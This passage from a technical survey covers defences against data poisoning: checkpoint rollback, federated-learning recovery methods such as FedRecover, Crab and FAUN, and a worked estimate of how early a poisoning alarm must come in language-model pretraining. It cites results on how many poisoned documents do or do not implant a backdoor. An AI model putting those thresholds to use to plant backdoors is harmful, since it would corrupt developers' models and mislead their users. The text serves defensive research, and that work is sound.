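Returning to a checkpoint removes everything the model has learned since, harmful or not. To resume training properly, the developer needs the weights, the optimiser state, the position in the learning-rate schedule and the order of the data. Souly and colleagues could restart Pythia in the middle of its original run because Pythia's developers had published the code, checkpoints and optimiser states.

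Storing the checkpoints is affordable. With the Adam optimiser, a checkpoint stores three numbers per weight. At four bytes each, one checkpoint of a 13-billion-parameter model takes 156 gigabytes, and 100 checkpoints take about 16 terabytes.

Choosing the right checkpoint is harder. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, point out that a server in federated learning may have identified the malicious clients but still not know in which round they began to attack. It then can't tell which of its saved models is clean. They propose replaying the whole run without those clients, using records of what the honest ones sent. The replayed model soon differs from the original, so the old updates no longer fit. The server corrects them with

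$$\hat{g}_t^{\,i} = \bar{g}_t^{\,i} + H_t^i\,(\hat{w}_t - \bar{w}_t)$$

where $\bar{g}_t^{\,i}$ is the update that client $i$ originally sent in round $t$, $\bar{w}_t$ and $\hat{w}_t$ are the original and replayed models, and $H_t^i$ estimates how the client's gradient changes with the weights. Without the correction, the recovered models were close to random guessing.

Estimation errors add up, so the clients still compute real updates in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, the last five rounds, and whenever an estimate looks abnormally large. In a test on handwritten digits with 40 malicious clients out of 100, attack success fell from 100% to 1%, the same as after full retraining, and the honest clients did 88% less work than full retraining would have required.

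In exchange, the server has to store a lot of data. The experiments needed up to 200 gigabytes, and Cao and colleagues estimate that a small image network trained by a million clients would need about 100 terabytes. For a model with 7 billion weights, 100 machines training for 10,000 steps would produce 14 petabytes of updates. *PDLRecover* (2025) also objects that the stored updates can expose the clients' data to the server.

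*Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes Crab, a method that reduces how much training history is stored and replayed. Crab saves only the rounds in which the model changed most and, from those rounds, only the updates of the clients that contributed most to the change. Once the malicious clients are identified, it estimates how much they affected each saved model and rolls back to the latest one whose estimate is below a set threshold. That model doesn't have to be perfectly clean, which helps with recovery from backdoor attacks because a model trained on only a little poison may not have learned the backdoor.

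### Recovery without a full replay

*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents FAUN, a method that keeps the poisoned model and needs only the last ten updates from the malicious clients. FAUN averages these updates to estimate the direction in which the clients were pushing the model. It then uses a small clean dataset to make that direction as harmful as possible, and removes the result from the model over a few rounds. The honest clients then train for a few dozen more rounds to restore accuracy.

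The comparison below used handwritten digits and a backdoor planted by 6 of 20 clients. Before recovery, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time.

| Method | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAUN | 0.5% | 97.3% | 124 seconds |
| Crab | 0.8% | 93.7% | 338 seconds |
| FedRecover | 0.5% | 90.4% | 744 seconds |
| Retraining without the attackers | 0.3% | 97.8% | 406 seconds |

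FedRecover took longer than retraining, probably because the server had to estimate so many updates. It is designed to reduce the work done by phones and other weak devices, which it can do even if it is slower overall. It was also about seven points less accurate than retraining, whereas Cao and colleagues had found almost no difference in their tests.

FAUN had the correct list of attackers in these tests, but in practice some may escape detection and attack again during the repair. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (2025) studies such attacks and proposes recovery methods designed to withstand them. Because FAUN works by removing clients, it also would not help a developer whose own web data contained the poison.

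Some systems roll back automatically. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) describes one that discards a round of federated training if the estimated loss rises by more than a set factor, then restores the last approved checkpoint. In the paper's experiments, training sometimes failed to recover from a severe attack by itself, even after several clean rounds. A rule based on rising loss would rarely react to a backdoor.

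### A worked example: how late an alarm can be

The following is a rough calculation, not a published result. In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few to implant the gibberish backdoor. If the poisoned documents are spread evenly through training, the model sees the hundredth 40% of the way through a run with 250 of them, and 20% of the way through a run with 500. A useful alarm should come roughly before these points, because if the developer then removes all the remaining poisoned documents, the model will have seen no more than the 100 that were too few in the experiments.

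A later alarm means repeating part of the run. If it comes at the end, the developer must repeat 60% of the training to restart from the 40% mark, or 80% to restart from the 20% mark. By contrast, the longest rollback in the public record of *K2-Horizon* covered less than 1% of that model's pretraining.

The calculation so far assumes that the developer removes all the remaining poison. A real filter would miss some. Suppose there are $N$ poisoned documents, the filter catches a share $c$ of those still to come, and the model should see no more than 100 in total. The latest suitable checkpoint is then at the fraction

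$$f = \frac{100/N - (1-c)}{c}$$

of the run.

| Share of remaining poison the filter catches | Latest checkpoint with 250 documents | Latest checkpoint with 500 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 20% |
| 90% | 33% | 11% |
| 80% | 25% | Start of the run |
| 60% | Start of the run | None |

A weak filter therefore makes most of the saved checkpoints useless. With 500 poisoned documents and a filter that catches 60%, even retraining from scratch would expose the model to the 200 it missed. The developer wouldn't know $N$ and would have to guess it from the flagged documents or plan for a bad case.

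The limit of 100 is uncertain. Although 100 documents failed to plant a backdoor when spread over a whole run, the same number might do harm by midway through one. In the failed runs, the model saw much more clean text between poisoned documents, which gave it more time to forget them. The learning rate may matter too. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama with a steadily falling learning rate, poison at the very end had little effect. If the same holds in pretraining, the last of 100 documents spread over a whole run would teach the model less than the last of 100 concentrated in its first 40%. A model that has seen 100 may also be close to acquiring the backdoor, so a few poisoned documents left in the data could complete it. A cautious developer would roll back to an earlier checkpoint than the table suggests.

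The window may be narrower for other attacks. The rare-string backdoor of Hu and colleagues had almost no effect when they used a tenth of the usual poison. By the same reasoning, and with the same doubts, a useful alarm would have to come in the first tenth of pretraining. It would also have to come from the training records, because tests with the correct trigger hardly revealed that backdoor even at the end of pretraining.
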